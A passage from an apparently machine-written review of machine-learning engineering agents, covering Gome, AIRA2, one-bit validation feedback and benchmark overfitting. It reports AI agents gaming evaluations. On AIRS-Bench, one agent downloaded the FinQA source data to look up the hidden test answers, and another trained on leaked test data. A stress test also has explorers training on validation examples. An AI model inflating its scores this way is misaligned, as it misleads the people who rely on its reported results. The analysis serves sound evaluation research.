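| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 18.7% | 19.3% | +0.6 | 16.0% |
| Grok-4 | 2 | 18.7% | 20.0% | +1.3 | 17.3% |
| Grok-4.1 | 2 | 18.7% | 21.3% | +2.6 | 20.0% |
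| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 22.7% | 23.4% | +0.7 | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2 | 25.3% | 28.0% | +2.7 | 24.0% |
| o3 | 3 | 26.7% | 32.5% | +5.8 | 22.7% |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 28.0% | 35.1% | +7.1 | 24.0% |

Gome is behind with the three weakest models and ahead with the other seven. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a crossover in the middle of the table, but the differences near it are too small to show where it lies. One competition accounts for 1.3 points in a single run. Gome's lead of 0.6 points with GPT-5-mini, over two runs, amounts to one medal in 150 attempts, and its lead with DeepSeek-R1 amounts to one or two medals in 225. Its deficit of 1.8 points with GPT-4o amounts to four medals.

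The leads of 5.8 points with o3 and 7.1 points with GPT-5 are about 13 and 16 medals in 225 attempts. If the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 2.1 points, as in AIRA-dojo, the first lead is almost three standard errors and the second is more than three, so luck is unlikely to explain either.

The results over time also fit the prediction. With GPT-4o, Gome improved quickly and then levelled off, and Gome-MCTS caught up. With o3 and GPT-5, Gome stayed ahead for the whole 12 hours.

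It is less clear that the results apply to tree search in general. Gome-MCTS uses tanh(v) as the reward for an accepted program with score v, or −tanh(v) if a lower score is better, and −1 for a rejected program. AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.80 become rewards of about 0.69 and 0.66. Two branches with these average rewards and ten visits each would then get almost equal numbers of further visits under its selection rule. When the metric is an error of more than a few units, every accepted program gets a reward close to −1, the same as a rejected one, so the scores provide almost no guidance for the search. Toledo and colleagues had avoided both problems by rescaling scores within each run.

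Gome-MCTS also stops early when it reaches a score good enough for a medal. If that is the validation score, an inflated score could end the search too soon.

Gome still does better in a different comparison. With o3 and 24 hours, it won medals in 36.4% of runs on a V100, while an agent from Toledo and colleagues won them in 31.6% with the same model and time limit on the much faster H200. Here too, the agents differed in far more than the search method.

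The ML-Master results are harder to rely on. Its developers had reported 29.3% with DeepSeek-R1 on an A100 GPU, but the rerun produced 22.7%. That drop of 6.6 percentage points is nearly as large as Gome's lead over Gome-MCTS with GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to slower hardware, a different software environment, chance and stricter rules on outside information.

Gome's headline figures are identical to those Yang and colleagues reported for R&D-Agent in October 2025, including the medal rate, valid submissions (96.0%), results above the median (45.3%) and gold medals (16.4%), so both papers probably describe the same runs. But ML-Master with GPT-5, also given 12 hours and a V100, scores 16.9% in the October paper and 24.0% in the Gome paper. This 7-point difference between papers from overlapping teams makes the baseline weak evidence for any exact margin.

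Newer models have since overtaken all ten, so the comparison covers only the lower part of the range that matters now. If the trend continued, reasoning would have an even larger advantage with newer models. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) went further with ReASearch, which lets the model control the whole search through tools. ReASearch matched or beat specialised methods on 14 tasks with the same budgets. Brilliantov and colleagues later ran matched tests of MLE harnesses with stronger models.

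### Which parts of Gome mattered

Zhang and colleagues also removed Gome's components one at a time, using GPT-5 and three runs per version.

| Version | Medal rate | Share of changes accepted | Correlation of validation and test gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 35.1% | 41.1% | 0.92 |
| Without structured reasoning | 25.8% | 22.6% | 0.83 |
| Without success memory | 28.9% | 36.2% | 0.87 |
| Without parallel traces | 32.4% | 41.3% | 0.88 |

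Replacing Gome's structured reasoning with simple prompts to correct errors lowered its medal rate by 9.3 points, or about 21 medals in 225 attempts. This is the clearest evidence that diagnosis helps, because the rest of the system stayed the same. The simplified version also scored 2.2 points below Gome-MCTS with GPT-5. That difference is too small to be sure of, but it is consistent with the idea that an agent that can't diagnose its programs well does better by searching.

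Zhang and colleagues call the share of accepted changes the improvement rate and use it as evidence that pipelines can be improved in small steps. The rate is less informative than it looks. Since the model itself determines which changes are accepted, the rate partly measures how readily the model accepts them.

The parallel traces mattered less here than in the R&D-Agent study, where using a single chain lowered the medal rate to 25.3%. The two versions may not have been equivalent, and the earlier result came from one run.

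The correlation in the last column measures how well gains in validation score ranked the gains in test score. It was 0.92, so larger validation gains usually meant larger test gains. There can still be a few large errors at a correlation this high, and one is enough to lose a medal if it affects the final choice.

### How well the acceptance check caught deceptive gains

A validation score can also be far too optimistic and still lead the search to a good solution. Zhang and colleagues entered Gome in a live Kaggle competition to forecast shop sales in Ecuador. Over 37 rounds of changes, its validation error fell from 0.485 to 0.318. The largest gain came from using one model to predict whether a product would sell at all and another to predict how much. Gome's error on the leaderboard was 0.431, which still placed it in the top 15%. The best human entry had a leaderboard error of 0.378,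 so Gome's validation error had made it seem well ahead.

The acceptance check is meant to catch a more harmful case, in which a change improves the validation score but worsens the test score. Zhang and colleagues report that it rejected six of nine such deceptive gains (66.7%) in 90 iterations on a single task, predicting how fast RNA molecules break down. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 93%.

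| Iteration | Change in validation error | Change in test error | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | −63.8% | +0.3% | reject |
| 26 | −5.1% | +1.4% | reject |
| 32 | −57.6% | +137.5% | reject |
| 40 | −0.2% | +6.3% | accept |
| 47 | −11.9% | +0.4% | reject |
| 49 | −5.8% | +1.2% | accept |
| 57 | −69.8% | +0.3% | reject |
| 77 | −0.1% | +0.03% | reject |
| 80 | −0.1% | +0.03% | accept |

In seven of the nine cases, the test error rose by less than 1.5%, which may be noise. Only two changes did serious harm, and the check caught one of them. A check that rejected every change would have caught all nine, so the detection rate means little without the number of real improvements the check rejected, which the case study does not give. Zhang and colleagues did not run an agent that ranks by score for comparison. They assumed a figure of 0% because, they reasoned, such an agent would accept any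 improvement in validation score.

In their main example, iteration 32, the model changed the training process to weight measurements according to their uncertainty. Validation error fell from the starting program's 0.6948 to 0.2945, while test error rose from 0.2688 to 0.6382. Gome rejected the change. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a score-driven agent would have accepted it.

The feedback from that iteration points to a simpler explanation. It includes a comparison showing that the new validation error, 0.2945, was worse than the best so far, 0.2559. A greedy policy would also have rejected the change. The model's diagnosis was that the uncertainty of the measurements was only weakly related to their values, but the score alone was enough to make the right decision.

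In the same run, Zhang and colleagues counted 31 of the 90 iterations as successful. In another 35, GPT-5 confidently proposed a change that did not help, and 21 ran out of memory or time. The remaining three were the deceptive gains that the check missed.

The validation scores also look unreliable. Before iteration 32, the validation error was 2.6 times the test error, and afterwards it was less than half the test error. In iterations 23 and 57, the validation error fell by more than 60% while the test error hardly moved. Overfitting would not normally cause such sudden changes, so a more likely cause is a change in how the programs calculated their validation scores, even though Gome's settings fix the data split and random seed.

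## March 2026: testing whether the decline was overfitting or noisy measurement

Toledo and colleagues had attributed the decline in AIRA-dojo's 90-hour runs to overfitting. In those runs, each program calculated its own validation score. In AIRA2, which appeared in March 2026, the harness calculates every score. With this change the decline disappeared, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues concluded that the cause had been "evaluation noise rather than true data memorization".

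### How AIRA2 searches

AIRA2 uses evolutionary search. An orchestrator, the central part of the harness, stores every program with its score. Eight workers write new programs in parallel, each on its own H200 GPU, and each worker gets its next job from the orchestrator as soon as it finishes the last one. The job is usually to revise one earlier program, but 15% of the time it is to combine two.

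The orchestrator picks these earlier programs by rank. If there are N programs and program i has rank rᵢ, with 1 the best, the probability of picking it is

p(i) = (N − rᵢ + 1)^(1/T) / Σⱼ (N − rⱼ + 1)^(1/T).

Hambardzumyan and colleagues set T to 0.2, which makes the exponent 5. With ten programs to choose from, the orchestrator picks the best one 45% of the time and one of the worst five 2% of the time. With 100 programs, it picks the best one 6% of the time.

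Ranks, like ML-Master's rewards, do not depend on the metric's scale. At first, they also limit how many attempts the search wastes on a single program with a false score. But programs derived from it may inherit its faulty scoring code, report the same false score and soon fill the top ranks.

### Four safeguards

To prevent this, AIRA2 scores programs with Hidden Consistent Evaluation. Before the search begins, it randomly divides the labelled data into 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final submission. For the phone company's 10,000 customers, that would be 8,000, 1,000 and 1,000 rows. The division stays the same for every program and every seed, so no program can rank higher just because it was validated on easier customers.

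The agent never sees the answers for the 2,000 customers outside the training part. An AIRA2 agent could still build an input from the answer column, as MLE-STAR did without its leakage check, but only from the training answers. That input would be useless for the search customers because the program lacks their answers, and a poor score would reveal the fault.

The orchestrator runs each submitted program in a separate container (an isolated copy of the software environment), calculates the metric with its own code and returns only the result. This means errors in the agent's validation code can't affect the search, and the agent can't improve its score by changing how it measures itself. The harness also no longer has to extract a score from the program's printed output, which it might misread.

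When time runs out, the orchestrator submits the program with the best score on the last 1,000 customers, which had no influence on the search. A program that ranked high through luck on the search customers is unlikely to be as lucky on these.

### A perfect score from a type error

Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe a bug that external scoring would have caught. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers a person preferred, or whether the person called it a tie. The metric was log loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A perfect model scores 0, and a model that gives all three outcomes equal probability scores ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

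The agent's program stored the true outcomes as text, such as "winner_model_b", but passed the numbers 0, 1 and 2 to the scoring function as the possible outcomes. The function found no match in any row, so it had nothing to add up and returned 0.0 regardless of the predictions.

A harness that doesn't check this score would rank the program first and eventually submit it, although the model was unremarkable. As in the earlier calculation, where 1% of programs were faulty, a longer search is more likely to produce a program with such a fault and so can end with a worse result.

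Scikit-learn fixed this problem in *Version 1.7* (2025), and the function now raises an error when the true labels are missing from the list of possible ones. External scoring also protects the search from similar bugs that nobody has found yet.

### What the safeguards cost

AIRA2 trains on only 80% of the labelled data and does not retrain on the rest before submitting, while competing agents could use all of it. Someone also has to prepare the splits for each task. In the kidney task, for example, only five labelled images remain after MLE-bench sets aside its test set, so a tenth of the data would be half an image. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect future agents to be able to prepare the splits themselves.

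The small search part also makes each score less precise. For a classifier with 80% accuracy, the standard error is 1.26 points on 1,000 customers, but only 0.40 points in a cross-validation over all 10,000. The protocol roughly triples sampling error. If results improve anyway, the worst errors must have come from something other than sampling, such as bugs, leakage or splits that were not comparable.

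### Results over 72 hours

Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared the complete system with versions that each lacked one component. They used the 30-task subset of MLE-bench, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview as the language model, three seeds per task and 72 hours per run. In the version without the protocol, the agents chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores, as in AIRA-dojo. The table gives the average percentile rank.

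| Version of AIRA2 | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without the evaluation protocol | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Independent attempts instead of evolution | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Single-turn operators | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| One GPU instead of eight | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |

The protocol made the largest difference of any component except the extra GPUs, and by 72 hours it mattered more than they did. At 24 hours, AIRA2 had the same average with one GPU and the protocol as with eight GPUs and no protocol. At 72 hours, the one-GPU version was 7 points ahead.

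The standard errors are between 3.4 and 4.3 points, so the effect of the protocol is 2.7 standard errors at 24 hours and 3.6 at 72 hours. These standard errors also include the large differences between tasks, but both versions ran on the same tasks, so the evidence is probably stronger than these figures suggest.

For the same reason, the complete system's rise from 71.8 to 76.0 is more convincing than a standard error of about 3.5 makes it look. Between 24 and 72 hours, its percentile rank rose on 24 of the 30 tasks, stayed at 100 on four, and fell by about 2 points on each of the other two.

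The paper is inconsistent about the size of the protocol's effect. Its text gives gains of 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72, but the averages in its results table imply 15.0 and 19.7. This may be because some tasks had more runs than others, which would make an average over runs differ from an average over tasks. Thirty tasks with three seeds each make 90 runs, but the medal rates without the protocol, 46.5% and 47.5%, are not possible with 90 runs. They match 47 and 48 medals in 101 runs.

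Without the protocol, the averages show a plateau, although the text also describes performance as peaking early and then degrading. The drop from 56.8 to 56.3 is far smaller than the standard error, and the medal rate rose slightly. The experiment therefore reproduced the lack of progress in long runs much more clearly than the decline.

Results without the protocol were also very uneven. At 24 hours, these runs won gold medals almost as often as the complete system (30.7% against 32.2%). The one-GPU version had the same average percentile as the runs without the protocol but won gold in only 20.0% of runs, so the runs without the protocol must have included many very poor results that lowered their average. Their standard error implies a standard deviation of about 40 points between runs, compared with 33 for the complete system. A little extra noise in every score would probably have lowered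 most runs by a few points. Bugs like the false 0.0 would ruin some runs and leave others unaffected, which fits these results better.

AIRA2's lead over other agents was small. MARS+, the best of the others at 24 hours, had an average percentile of 69.9 with two GPUs and won more medals than AIRA2 (64.4% against 57.8%). In an April 2026 revision of the paper, Hambardzumyan and colleagues reported that AIRA2 with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an average percentile of 81.5 at 24 hours and 83.1 at 72 hours. Its scores rose quickly in the first few hours and then levelled off. The comparison with and without the protocol used the older model, so it can't show whether self-reported scores would hurt results as much with a stronger model.

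### Did the agents memorise the validation data?

AIRA2 still scores successive programs on the same search rows and uses the scores to decide which to develop, so adaptive overfitting remains possible. Hambardzumyan and colleagues reasoned that if AIRA2 were overfitting, the program with the best search score would do worse on the test set as the run went on, and choosing a program by its score on the untouched rows would give clearly better results.

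They found neither effect. The test result of the program with the best search score improved throughout the run, and choosing programs by their scores on the untouched rows made only a marginal difference. Oracle selection would have gained about 4 percentile points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72. In AIRA-dojo it had gained 9 to 13 points, but those were points of medal rate, so the figures are not directly comparable.

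Overfitting should appear first on small datasets. Cawley and Talbot's optimiser began to overfit 64 cases after 30 to 40 steps. The search part of the bird song task has only about 26 recordings, but AIRA2's percentile rank on that task still rose from 98.3 at 24 hours to 98.8 at 72 hours.

This is good evidence that AIRA2 did not seriously overfit its search rows. Hambardzumyan and colleagues explained the design by saying that using one validation set for both search and final selection "inevitably leads to overfitting", but their results show little sign of it within 72 hours. Reserving a tenth of the data for the final choice may therefore have been unnecessary, and those rows might have been more useful for training.

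Mild overfitting could slow progress without reversing it, so a rising curve can't rule it out. The final choice also relies on few rows, so it is noisy, and this noise could cancel a modest advantage.

There is less evidence that the earlier agents also avoided overfitting. The programs in AIRA-dojo could read every validation answer, whereas an AIRA2 agent receives only one number per submitted program, so AIRA2's protocol may have prevented overfitting as well as removed noise. The ablation can't separate the two explanations because it removed the fixed split, the hidden labels, the external scoring and the separate rows for the final choice all at once. A useful test would keep the fixed split and external scoring but let the agents see the validation answers. If results still kept improving, noise would be the better explanation for the earlier decline.

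The risk of overfitting also depends on how many programs an agent evaluates. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that an agent with one GPU can evaluate between one and 20 programs a day on tasks that need a lot of computing. At that rate, eight workers would evaluate at most about 480 in three days. The researchers warn that true overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

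How much this helps may also depend on the agent. Brilliantov and colleagues later found that hidden validation reduced the selection gap of independent coding sessions only from 5.4 to 4.5 percentile points.

### Correct scores for copied answers

External scoring measures whether a program's predictions are correct, but it doesn't show how the program produced them. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent machine-learning research, where it beat the best published result on 11 tasks. When they read the code by hand, they found problems in five of those 11.

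The most serious case was FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. The test labels were hidden, but the agent downloaded the original dataset from GitHub, built a table matching the test questions to their answers, and scored a perfect 1.0. The best published result was 0.78. In another task, the agent trained on downloaded data that turned out to be the benchmark's test set.

The six results without such problems were four predictions of molecular properties, a forecast of ride-share demand and a language task about what pronouns refer to. The revised paper's abstract counts only these six.

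### Evolution against independent attempts

The version without evolution is a form of Best-of-N with reliable scores. Each worker started every program from scratch, with no memory of earlier ones, and the orchestrator picked the best at the end. This version scored 64.0 at 24 hours, compared with 71.8 for the complete system, and gained only 1.2 points over the next two days. By then the complete system was 10.8 points ahead, or about 2.2 standard errors.

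Independent attempts also used the hardware poorly. After 72 hours on eight GPUs, they scored less than 2 points higher than evolution on a single GPU, which used an eighth of the GPU hours. Parallel work was more efficient when workers could build on each other's programs. With this sharing, eight GPUs running for three hours scored 3.1 points higher than one GPU running for 24 hours, although both used 24 GPU hours.

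These results favour building on earlier programs, but they don't show that evolution is the best way to do so, since a greedy policy and MCTS also do this. The ablations did not compare these policies under the new protocol, so they can't show whether noise hid differences between them in AIRA-dojo.

### Interactive against single-turn operators

AIRA2's workers are ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning and running commands. Before submitting a program, they can explore the data, try an idea on a small scale, and fix crashes. With single-turn operators, as in AIDE, the model instead writes each program in one response.

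The interactive workers were ahead of the single-turn operators by 5.5 points after three hours, 3.2 after 24 and 2.3 after 72. Hambardzumyan and colleagues concluded that interaction mainly saves time. The single-turn operators also get the output and error messages of earlier programs, but only between attempts, so they need more attempts to make the same repairs. The comparison therefore tests how much the timing of rich feedback matters, and provides little evidence about whether the model needs such feedback.

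Each of these leads is about one standard error or less, so the narrowing could be partly due to chance. At 72 hours, the single-turn version won one more gold medal than the complete system.

One run shows how a log can provide useful information even when the score is reliable. The task was to predict magnetic interactions between pairs of atoms. A worker had the model predict electric charges as well, and the score got worse. In the next step, the agent noticed that training had taken only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed and that the error was still falling. It concluded that the idea was sound but the training too short, and trained a larger model for longer. The new program was good enough for a bronze medal. Combining it with the data preparation from a much weaker program then led to silver and eventually gold.

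A strictly greedy policy would have returned to the higher-scoring program from before the change. AIRA2 could continue from the changed program because its orchestrator sometimes picks lower-ranked programs. The agent needed the log to diagnose the short training run, and the orchestrator's score then confirmed the diagnosis.

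## June 2026: how much validation information agents need

AIRA2's agents received one number for each program they submitted. Bertran and colleagues tested whether an agent needs even that much. They wanted to explain why years of reusing the same benchmarks had caused so little overfitting. Building on work by Arora and Zhang (2021), they hypothesised that successful training strategies are short. An engineer may look at hundreds of validation scores, but the strategy they keep is usually a familiar type of model, an optimiser and a few settings. Such a strategy fits in a line or two, so it can hold little information about the quirks of a particular validation set.

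In one experiment, an agent searched as usual, and a fresh agent then had to reproduce its results from a very short description. In a second experiment, the searching agent learned only whether each new model had beaten its best so far.

All the agents used Claude Opus in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The searching agent, called the explorer, edited a training script, trained a model and submitted it to a separate program that held the validation data. The explorer had no validation examples in its files. A holdout set the same size as the validation set served as test data, and only the experimenters could score models on it.

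### Reproducing a model from 32 tokens

In the first experiment, the explorer got an ordinary numerical score for each model. Whenever a model set a new best score (an improvement checkpoint), another agent read the explorer's logs, results and best script and described the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens. Two more agents checked the description for up to four rounds, one by comparing it with the explorer's code and the other by writing a trial script from it to find ambiguities.

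The final description went to a fresh agent, the reproducer, which otherwise had only the training data and some starter files. It had to write and run a training script in at most three attempts, without tuning any settings. The experimenters then scored the resulting model.

One description for CIFAR-10 gave the type of convolutional network, layer width, learning rate, batch size and a few other settings. The descriptions for WikiText-103, a language-modelling task, were closer to code, with "12L 768" meaning 12 layers of width 768. That strategy changed about 30 settings from their defaults. When the experimenters shortened its description step by step, the reproduced models stayed as good down to 16 tokens but became much worse at eight, when the description no longer included the batch size and two design choices.

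The next table gives the results for 32 tokens. The 64-token descriptions had the same success rates.

| Task | Validation cases | Checkpoints | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from census data | 50,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Synthetic gene-expression data | 20,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Sentiment of sentences (SST-2) | 20,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Preferences between chatbot answers | 5,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Language modelling (WikiText-103) | 5 million tokens | 5 | 5 |
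| Image generation (CIFAR-100) | 5,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Image classification (ImageNet) | 25,000 | 7 | 5 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-10) | 5,000 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | | 41 | 38 |

A checkpoint counted as reproduced if the explorer's validation score was at most 5% better than the reproducer's, in relative terms. This is a generous margin. If the explorer's model is 94% accurate, a reproducer's model with 89.5% accuracy passes, although it makes 75% more mistakes.

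On some tasks, a reproducer could pass without a description. Bertran and colleagues gave reproducers a blank description on six of the eight tasks, and the reproducers did about as well as the explorer's first model. They averaged 91.1% accuracy on SST-2 and 79.2% on the census data. The best models in the one-bit experiment reached 94.3% and 81.9%, only about 3.5% higher in relative terms. If the explorers with numerical scores ended at a similar level, reproducers with a blank description would usually have passed all eight checkpoints on these two tasks.

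The gene-expression task is stronger evidence. Reproducers without a description averaged 61.8%, while the best one-bit model reached 74.9%, so the descriptions must have carried information about the later models. The experimenters also generated this dataset themselves, so Claude cannot have seen it in training.

Memorisation is harder to rule out for the seven public datasets. If a language model saw the validation examples during training, a short description may work only because the model already knows the rest. Bertran and colleagues argue against this by noting that the explorers improved gradually and that very short descriptions failed. They also banned pretrained image models on ImageNet. But Claude has probably read many papers whose methods other researchers tuned on the standard CIFAR-10 test images. The CIFAR-10 task's validation and holdout sets are two halves of those images,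 so the holdout would not reveal any overfitting inherited from the papers.

Short descriptions also depend on shared knowledge. An agent that knows how people train image networks can understand "batch 128" without further explanation. An unusual strategy would need a longer description, even if it overfitted no more than a familiar one.

### One bit per attempt

In the second experiment, the explorer submitted models as before but was told only "improved" or "did not improve". In the customer example, the agent would learn that the boosted trees beat the logistic regression, but not that the scores were 0.83 and 0.80. Unlike Blum and Hardt's Ladder, this version returns no score and counts any improvement, however small.

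The one-bit explorers matched or slightly exceeded the others on the holdout data in all eight tasks, with three runs per task under each kind of feedback. Bertran and colleagues suggest that agents mostly choose between strategies that differ a lot, so nearly all they need to know is the direction of a change. This explanation should hold less well late in a competition, when the remaining improvements are small and a real gain is hard to distinguish from luck.

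### Counting the possible histories

One-bit feedback also makes it possible to prove a limit on overfitting. With so little feedback, one can list every model the agent might have produced and apply the union bound to the whole list, even though the bound does not normally cover an agent that reacts to its scores.

If the training data and all the agent's random choices are fixed, its behaviour depends only on the answers it receives. Running the agent once for every possible sequence of answers would produce a set of models that doesn't depend on the validation data, because the sequences can be listed without using that data. The real run must follow one of these sequences, so a bound that covers every model in the set also covers the models from the real run.

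The first submission always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat. To identify the model at improvement j, one only needs to know which of the later queries produced the other j − 1 improvements. If the agent may make T queries, the number of possibilities is

N_j = (T − 1 choose j − 1).

Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then limit the difference between the validation accuracy and the true accuracy of that model to

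ε_j = √( ln(2N_j / δ_j) / (2n) ),

where n is the number of validation cases and δ_j is the allowed probability of error at improvement j. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 queries and seven improvements and divided a 5% probability of error equally, so that δ_j = 0.05/7. With 5,000 validation cases, the formula gives these limits.

| Improvement | Possible histories | Largest error, in percentage points |
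|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 49 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 18,424 | 3.9 |
| 7 | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

The limits hold for all seven improvements at once with 95% probability, provided the experimenter sets the numbers of queries and improvements before the run. Accounting for fourteen million histories loosens the limits by only 2.3 points because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of histories.

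Numerical scores weaken the guarantee considerably. Accuracy on 5,000 cases can take 5,001 values, so the 49 answers before the last query allow 5,001⁴⁹ histories, and the same argument gives a limit of about 21 points. In practice, the explorers given numerical scores did not overfit noticeably either, so on these tasks the one-bit feedback mainly made it possible to prove that the scores were reliable.

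A sharper inequality for right-or-wrong outcomes gives narrower intervals when accuracy is high. At 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the true accuracy lies between 2.5 points below the validation score and 2.0 points above it, rather than within 4.7 points either way. On the five classification tasks, validation and holdout accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points. If the intervals for an early and a late model do not overlap, the agent has almost certainly made real progress.

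The guarantee depends heavily on the amount of validation data. With about 52 validation recordings, as in MLE-bench's bird song task, and a metric such as accuracy, the formula would allow an error of 23 percentage points at the first improvement and 46 at the seventh, so restricting feedback cannot make up for such a small sample.

The same counting gives a looser limit for the short descriptions. If the language model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (an assumed figure), a 32-token description and 5,000 validation cases give a limit of about 20 points. This is far too pessimistic, because the count includes every meaningless string of tokens. The limit also applies only to the reproducer's model. The description experiment therefore supports the hypothesis mostly through its results, without a guarantee as useful as the one-bit experiment's.

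### When agents can read the validation examples

The AIRA2 ablation did not settle whether hiding the validation labels mattered. Bertran and colleagues ran a stress test in which the explorer could open the validation examples and their answers. They told the explorer that its only goal was to maximise the validation score and that past agents had done very well.

On five of the eight tasks, they also made overfitting easier in other ways. They reduced the CIFAR-10 validation set from 5,000 images to 200 and gave 10% of the images wrong labels, and they cut the ImageNet validation set to 500 images. On the other three tasks, they changed only the instructions and the access.

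The explorers trained on the validation examples in every task. Some mixed them into the training data, and others trained normally first, then on the validation examples alone. Validation scores kept rising while holdout results stalled or fell. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score.

A reproducer without the validation examples should lose any gain that comes from the examples themselves. This time the descriptions could be up to 128 tokens, and the reproducer had to ignore any mention of validation data. The experimenters flagged a checkpoint if the explorer's validation score was more than 5% better than the reproducer's.

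| Checkpoints | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gap above 10% | 38 | 0 |
| Gap of 10% or less | 6 | 58 |

The check flagged every badly overfitted checkpoint and wrongly flagged six of the other 64. It could be useful to someone who has no untouched labelled data left, since it needs only one more description and one more training run per candidate. Someone with a holdout set could measure the gap directly.

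These were easy cases, however. Training on the validation examples is a gross form of leakage, and the agent's advantage is bound to disappear when another agent no longer has them. Gradual overfitting through repeated scores could produce errors of one or two percent, which can decide a medal but are well below the thresholds in this test. The 102 checkpoints also come from far fewer runs, so they are not independent tests.

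The results support AIRA2's decision to hide the labels. A large validation set gave no protection on WikiText-103, where the explorer could train on the 5 million validation tokens. But the explorer was told to maximise the score at any cost, while the AIRA-dojo agents, which could also read their validation answers, were not. The stress test therefore can't show how often agents exploit such access without being told to.

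### Rich feedback from the training side

One bit of validation feedback per attempt worked just as well as a score because the explorer could also read its code, the training data, the output of its runs and its notes on earlier attempts. Only information from the validation set was restricted. The result is therefore consistent with that of Gome, which gained medals when its model diagnosed logs, scores and code.

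The agent could also have held back some training rows and calculated its own scores on them. With at least 20,000 training cases per task, such scores would have been fairly precise. Bertran and colleagues do not report how often this happened, so their experiment can't show that an agent could manage with one bit and no other measure of quality.

Many useful diagnoses need no validation labels. In the customer example, the "nan" loss in the log shows that training failed, which the agent could learn from a run on training rows alone. A list of the validation customers that a model got wrong is riskier, because the agent can work out those customers' labels and fit its next program to them.

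In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) calculated how much different kinds of validation feedback can reveal. In their system, one agent improves the harness of a second agent, which fixes software bugs. After each round, the first agent learns how the new harness did on 50 validation tasks. The table applies their formulas to those 50 tasks.

| Feedback after one round | Possible answers | Information, at most |
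|---|---|---|
| Improved or not | 2 | 1 bit |
| Number of tasks solved | 51 | 5.7 bits |
| Which tasks are newly solved, newly failed or unchanged | 3⁵⁰ | 79 bits |

Complete records of the validation attempts would reveal far more, so VERSE gives the improving agent only a summary of them. The summary includes the share of tasks solved, code numbers for tasks that changed, and how often the harness crashed, but not what the tasks were. The agent can read every record from the 110 training tasks.

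With only 50 validation tasks, the counting argument gives no useful guarantee. Even if the agent received just a score in each of the six rounds, the limit on the error would be more than 50 points. The validation scores were still good enough for choosing a harness. In 15 of 18 runs, the harness with the best validation result did at least as well on the main test tasks as the last harness, and in the other three it was at most 1.6 points worse.

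VERSE also provides some evidence that agents benefit from more feedback on training tasks. An existing system for improving harnesses raised the share of test tasks solved from 34.0% to 39.2%. When Wang and colleagues let the system's improving agent also rewrite its own tools and instructions, none of its new harnesses beat the original on validation. When the agent could also try a draft on a training task before submitting it, the share solved was 41.1%. That is only about 1.3 standard errors above 39.2%, and each figure comes from a single run of the search, so the more striking result is that the version that couldn't test its drafts failed to improve on the original.

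### More criteria, more ways to win

Limiting feedback to improvements protects less when there are several ways to improve. Suppose the phone company reports a separate AUROC for each type of contract. A program that is mediocre overall may still be the best for one type. This means many more programs can set a record, and each record reveals something about the validation customers.

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) derives how many test cases a reliable leaderboard needs in the worst case, when users may weight the criteria as they like. For a fixed number of criteria, the required number of test cases grows with log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria exceeds a constant multiple of log k, the required number of test cases grows with √k, so an extra criterion can remove much of the Ladder's protection.

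They tested this with an attack similar to Blum and Hardt's majority vote. Each submission used a random rule to decide which of two language models would answer each question. The attacker kept the rules that looked better from the leaderboard's feedback and combined them by majority vote into a final submission. On four benchmarks with five to ten criteria, this submission came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 49% of trials when the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score. The rate rose to 95% when the leaderboard revealed the separate scores of every submission, unless an earlier one had scored at least as well on all criteria and better on at least one.

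The attacker made between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions and was trying to overfit. AIRA2 would evaluate at most a few hundred programs in a run on demanding tasks, and its workers were trying to build good models. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

### Two searches that did overfit

One agent overfitted during an ordinary search, without being told to exploit the data. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, compare the speed and cost of agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Fully evaluating a single model on one benchmark can cost about $4,000, so they asked a coding agent to find a way of choosing 32 of 107 tasks so that a model's results on those 32 would predict its score on the full set.

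The agent had the results of six models on all 107 tasks. The researchers scored each method by fitting it to five of the models and measuring how well it predicted the sixth, leaving out each model in turn. The agent saw the average error and revised its method. The researchers then tested every method on a seventh model, whose results they had kept hidden.

| | Start of the search | After 34 methods |
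|---|---|---|
| Validation error, in percentage points | 2.43 | 0.01 |
| Error on the seventh model, in percentage points | 3.90 | 4.00 |

The agent had almost eliminated the validation error without improving its predictions for a new model. The search had far too little validation data for so many possible methods. The data covered 107 tasks, but the aim was to predict a new model's score, so the effective sample was only six models. The Kaggle competition with brain recordings from seven people had a similar problem. The agent could also read the results it was trying to predict, so its situation was closer to the stress test than to the one-bit experiment.

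The gap between the validation error and the error on the seventh model grew from 1.5 to 4.0 points, but the error on the seventh model itself rose by only 0.1. Anyone who relied on the validation error would have been badly misled about the method's accuracy, but their final method would have been about as good as the one they started with. With only one hidden model, the result could have been somewhat better or worse by chance.

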